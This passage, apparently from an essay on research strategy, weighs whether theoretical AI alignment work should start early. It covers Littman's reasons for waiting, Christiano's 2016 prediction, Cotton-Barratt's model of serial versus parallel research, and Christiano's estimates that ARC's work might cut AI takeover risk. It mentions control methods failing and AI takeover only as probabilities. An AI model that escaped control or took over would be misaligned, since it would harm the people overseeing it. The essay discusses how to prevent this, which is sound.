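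Littman's reason for waiting has also held up less well than Kaufman's. Littman thought that nobody could usefully study the safety of AGI without knowing what it would look like. In 2016 Christiano guessed that large neural networks, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and trained by some form of reinforcement learning, might be enough to reach human-level ability. He now considers this a good description of the AI of 2026. Although this is only one guess, and Christiano is judging it himself, it shows that somebody could have started studying roughly the right kind of system in 2016.

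Whether theory can wait also depends on how much of the work researchers can do in parallel. Suppose a problem takes 100 years of one researcher's time. Ten people could start now and finish in ten years, or a hundred could start in nine years and finish at the same time. If the work can all be done in parallel, the later start seems better, because those researchers would have nine more years of evidence about what to study. But if the problem consists of ten one-year steps that must be done in order, they will have finished only one step by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt received one of the 2015 grants to model choices of this kind. In his summary, he notes that more people can join work on distant problems later, whereas work on near ones has to happen now. He also notes that people are short-sighted and find it easier to answer questions close at hand.

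Christiano bases his case for starting on modest odds. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he doubts that watching them fail would teach anyone how to replace them. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Allowing for other benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within a year.
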